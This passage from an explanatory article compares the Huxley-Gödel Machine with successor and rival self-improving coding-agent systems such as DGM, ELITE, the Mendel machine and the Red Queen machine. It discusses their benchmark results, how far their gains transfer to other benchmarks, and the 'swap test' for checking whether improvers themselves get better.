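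Both agents used GPT-5 mini, so the comparison is fair. The result is close to a tie, with HGM's agent solving 83 unseen tasks and SWE-agent solving 82. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that their agent's design is better, but it is more convincing as evidence that an automated search can match a scaffold built by hand. This is notable because the search began with a single shell tool.

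"Human-level" therefore refers to the design of coding agents, and means that HGM's scaffold scored about as well as the best human-designed scaffold among the checked entries on one leaderboard in September 2025. No programmer attempted the tasks, so the results don't show how the agent compares with a human software engineer. The phrase is easy to misread, and The Decoder's news article on the release, *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*, uses "Human-level performance on SWE-Bench Verified" as the heading above the results.

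Language models may also have seen older SWE-bench tasks during training, so Wang and colleagues tested the agent on SWE-bench-Live Lite, which uses more recent GitHub issues. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it solved 27.0% of the tasks, ahead of the previous leaderboard best of 24.7%. This is further evidence that the scaffold works outside the tasks that shaped it. But the paper does not name the previous leader's model, so some or all of the lead may come from the newer model rather than the scaffold.

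Scores on the benchmarks used for the search have since risen well above these levels. By October 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* had cited a later system that reached 78.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model.

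## What have later comparisons and successor systems shown?

The best later comparison of HGM and DGM appeared in November 2026, from a group that includes five of HGM's eight authors, Schmidhuber among them. The two methods reached nearly the same scores, but HGM was faster and cheaper. Other systems have since beaten HGM. They kept its way of choosing parents but changed either the information an agent gets when it edits itself or how the agent's work is graded.

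### HGM and DGM under the same conditions

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), at Jilin University in China and KAUST, reran DGM and HGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. Their paper, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, introduces a rival method called Explore-then-Integrate (ELITE). All the searches started from the same scaffold, and DGM and HGM had about 800 tests each. The same language model wrote the self-modifications and attempted the tasks, whereas the HGM paper used a stronger model for the edits than for the tests.

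After each search, they tested the resulting agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot, none of which had been used in the search. The DeepSeek figures below are averages of three runs. With Qwen, ELITE was run three times, but DGM and HGM were run only once each.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
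| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, Pro | 33.3% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, Verified | 48.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, Polyglot | 50.0% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

With DeepSeek, HGM solved an average of one more task than DGM on Pro. HGM's three runs solved 52, 53 and 54 of the 60 tasks, while DGM's solved 51, 52 and 53. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from about one task in DGM's favor to three in HGM's. With Qwen, DGM finished one task ahead. These results give no good reason to think that either method finds better agents.

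The rates that Ren and colleagues report imply that HGM attempted about 59 self-modifications in its DeepSeek search and DGM about 25, so HGM had more chances to find a better agent. If HGM also chose much better parents, its lead should have been larger than one task.

HGM kept its advantage in speed, finishing in 15.7 hours with DeepSeek, compared with 43.2 for DGM. Part of this gap comes from the settings, because HGM ran 20 processes at once, while DGM made one self-modification at a time and ran up to eight tests in parallel. But HGM also used fewer tokens (an estimated 2.1 billion against 2.9 billion) and cost about $30 instead of $45, and running more processes in parallel would not have reduced DGM's token use or cost to HGM's level.

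With DeepSeek, DGM's and HGM's agents gained 27 and 28 points on Pro, but their average scores on Verified and Polyglot changed by less than one task. The gains carried over better with Qwen, where both agents solved three more Verified tasks than the starting agent and HGM's agent also solved four more Polyglot tasks. Ren and colleagues did not test the agents on other Pro tasks, so it isn't clear whether the agents had adapted to these 60 tasks or to Pro in general.

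This result is worse for HGM than the one in its own paper, where part of the gain carried over to SWE-bench Lite. The agent in that paper came from a search over 500 tasks, which may be harder to overfit than 60. Lite is also much closer to Verified than Polyglot is to Pro.

### Merging changes instead of picking winners

The dispute over how to pick parents doesn't apply to ELITE, because it keeps only one line of agents and uses no benchmark results during the search. In each of ten generations, a language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven focused improvements. The agent implements each one separately, starting from the same code. Simple scripts then discard any child that doesn't compile, fails to load its tools or changes files it shouldn't.

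Next, the agent reads a summary of every surviving child, picks one to three to study in full, and writes a new version that combines their compatible changes. The new version replaces the current agent if it passes stricter checks, including short trial runs of its tools and main loop.

In one generation, for example, one child learned to report whether a command had failed but timed out on very long output. Another could read the long output but didn't report failures. The merged agent did both, and in a local trial it returned all 100,000 lines of output along with the correct error code.

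With DeepSeek, ELITE came within two tasks of HGM on Pro, for about $8 and in 4.9 hours. It also transferred better, with each of its three runs beating every DGM and HGM run on both Verified and Polyglot. This is plausible because an agent can't overfit to test results that never influence the search. Still, Ren and colleagues were promoting ELITE, and they chose the conditions under which its rivals had to generalize. The near tie between DGM and HGM is easier to trust, since any bias from the shared authors would presumably have helped HGM.

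The checks matter a great deal to ELITE. Without them, it averaged 59.4% on Pro, slightly below the starting agent.

Ren and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing one child instead of merging. One version, which reached 85.0% on Pro, used a language model to compare the children in pairs, a method borrowed from *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). Another tested all seven children on the same 30 Pro tasks and made the highest scorer the next parent. It reached 91.7%, the highest Pro score in the paper and one task above HGM's best run.

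That result bears directly on the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch, the claim that an agent's score predicts its descendants' performance poorly. The version that always builds on the best-scoring child is extremely greedy, since it ignores clades and keeps no archive to return to. If scores were badly misleading, it should have got stuck, yet it outscored HGM.

But the result comes from one run, and the lead over HGM's average is only two tasks. The greedy version also used up to 2,100 tests (210 per generation), compared with HGM's 800. It had ELITE's method of proposing improvements, which HGM did not, and it only had to compare siblings, while HGM compares agents from across a tree.

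The tasks may also have been a poor test of any rule for choosing parents. In one DeepSeek run, Ren and colleagues later tested the seven children from the generation that produced the first accepted update. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, compared with 60.0% for the starting agent. The starting agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, so a single sensible change could bring most of the available gain. When nearly every branch leads to a good agent, the choice of branch matters little. A weakness of greedy search would more likely appear in a longer search or with a better starting agent.

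### Systems built on HGM

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps HGM's clade-based choice of parents but gives the chosen agent more to learn from. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, argue that the single failed task behind most self-modifications in DGM and HGM makes it hard to tell a general weakness from an accident. They add two kinds of comparison:

- The agent studies its own logs from two tasks and looks for a problem that affects both.
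- The agent compares its log with that of an agent from another branch that attempted the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the failing agent tries to work out what it did differently and adds that ability to its own code.

These comparisons use existing logs, so they need no extra tests. But when the Mendel machine decides what to test next, it favors tasks that some agent has already failed, so that more agents will have attempted the same tasks.

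Liu and colleagues gave HGM and the Mendel machine the same starting agent and the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and allowed each system 200 tests and 24 self-modifications. On the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3%, HGM 73.3% and the Mendel machine 78.3%. On the small Polyglot set, the starting agent scored 50.8%, HGM 77.9% and the Mendel machine 93.2%. The Mendel machine's lead over HGM is only three tasks on Verified but about nine on Polyglot.

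This comparison is fairer than the one between HGM and DGM in the HGM paper because both systems made the same number of self-modifications. But it still rests on very few runs, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and their ablation suggests that the scores may be very noisy. With only the comparison between an agent's own logs added, the system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than HGM with neither addition. With only the comparison between branches added, it scored 79.7%. Either the two additions help mainly in combination, or luck can shift a result by several tasks.

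The study also supports the finding that HGM's gains transfer poorly between benchmarks. HGM's agent from the Polyglot search gained 27 points on Polyglot, but on SWE-bench Pro it scored 13.3%, below the starting agent's 16.7%. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, it scored 43.3%, compared with the starting agent's 41.7%. The Mendel machine's agent scored 26.7% and 55.0% on the same two benchmarks. Changing the language model did much less harm. When Liu and colleagues ran HGM's SWE-bench agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same 60 tasks, it solved 70.0%, while the starting agent solved 45.0%.

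The Red Queen Gödel Machine also chooses parents by the pass rates of their clades, but it changes the grading during the search. In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues explain that their searches stalled under a fixed evaluation once all the strong agents looked about equally good. This is a particular problem for HGM, because nearly equal clade pass rates give it little basis for choosing where to search next.

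Their system therefore improves its evaluators along with its agents. It divides the search into periods during which the evaluator stays fixed. At the end of a period, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on examples with known answers. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators would not be comparable.

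For coding, the evaluator is a code reviewer that grades each solution alongside the benchmark's own tests. Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a version of HGM with fixed evaluators. On unseen tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, their agent solved 82.1% and HGM's solved 75.0%. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%. Each comparison used one run per system.

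The approach also extends HGM's search to work that has no automatic test. At about the same search cost, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the Red Queen agent's research papers and 21.8% of HGM's. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but the Red Queen agent also did better with the other three. On Olympiad proofs, the two systems tied at equal cost.

Iacob and colleagues built their baseline by replacing DGM's search in *Hyperagents* with HGM's, which they call more sample-efficient. Their choice shows that other researchers find HGM's search useful, but it isn't independent evidence for the mismatch. The Red Queen system and the Mendel machine both choose parents by clade, but so do their baselines, so these comparisons can't show what selecting by clade contributes.

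### The swap test

Most of these experiments ask which search ends with the highest-scoring agent. A claim about self-improvement goes further and holds that the agents also get better at making improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often researchers test this. They examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 26 claimed a better improvement procedure. Only four of those compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point and with equal budgets. (A language model did much of the coding for the audit, but a human coder independently checked these comparisons.)

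Chen and colleagues call this comparison a swap test. It is needed because a normal search changes the improver and the agent it improves at the same time. Suppose two agents both score zero, but any improver would raise the first by 10 points and the second by 80. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later one works on the second, the later improver will look far better, though both are equally skilled. More data from the same kind of search would not reveal the mistake.

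In a swap test, the original and updated improvers work on identical copies of a system. One of the four studies ran this test with a system called MetaRSI. The original improver raised the score by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2, which is direct evidence that the update made the improver better.

Comparing DGM with a version without self-improvement is a weaker test, because the two searches soon produce different agents and their improvers no longer work on the same code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes modifications, and used a similar control in which that procedure stays fixed. Rong He found that DGM's stronger agents did not make better edits, but this finding has the same limitation because each agent was editing different code.

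HGM is not among the 26 studies, but a swap test could help show whether its good clades come from skilled editing or good inherited code. The two are hard to separate in an ordinary HGM search because every agent edits its own code.

Researchers could take two agents from a finished HGM tree that have the same benchmark score but whose clades performed very differently. Each would modify a copy of the starting agent's code, using the same language model and the same number of attempts. If the agent with the better clade produced better modifications, metaproductivity would be partly a skill that benchmark scores don't measure. If the two did equally well, the difference between their clades would more likely come from the code their descendants inherited, or from luck.

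Only a difference in editing skill would show that HGM finds agents that are better at improving agents. Running the same test on HGM's first and last agents would show whether that skill grew during the search.

### Schmidhuber and Sakana AI

Sakana AI, one of the organizations behind DGM, announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) on 24 September that Schmidhuber was joining the company as Chief Scientific Advisor while keeping his current positions. He will help guide its new laboratory for recursive self-improvement. According to the announcement, ideas going back to his 1987 thesis "directly shaped" DGM.

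In the same month, Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, wrote that cheaper computing had made self-improvement in software practical. He defines true self-improvement as a learning algorithm that can change its own code in any computable way, inside a framework that keeps only useful changes. DGM and HGM meet this definition only in part, because their agents can change only the scaffold. Schmidhuber thinks full self-improvement will also require machines that can improve their own hardware.
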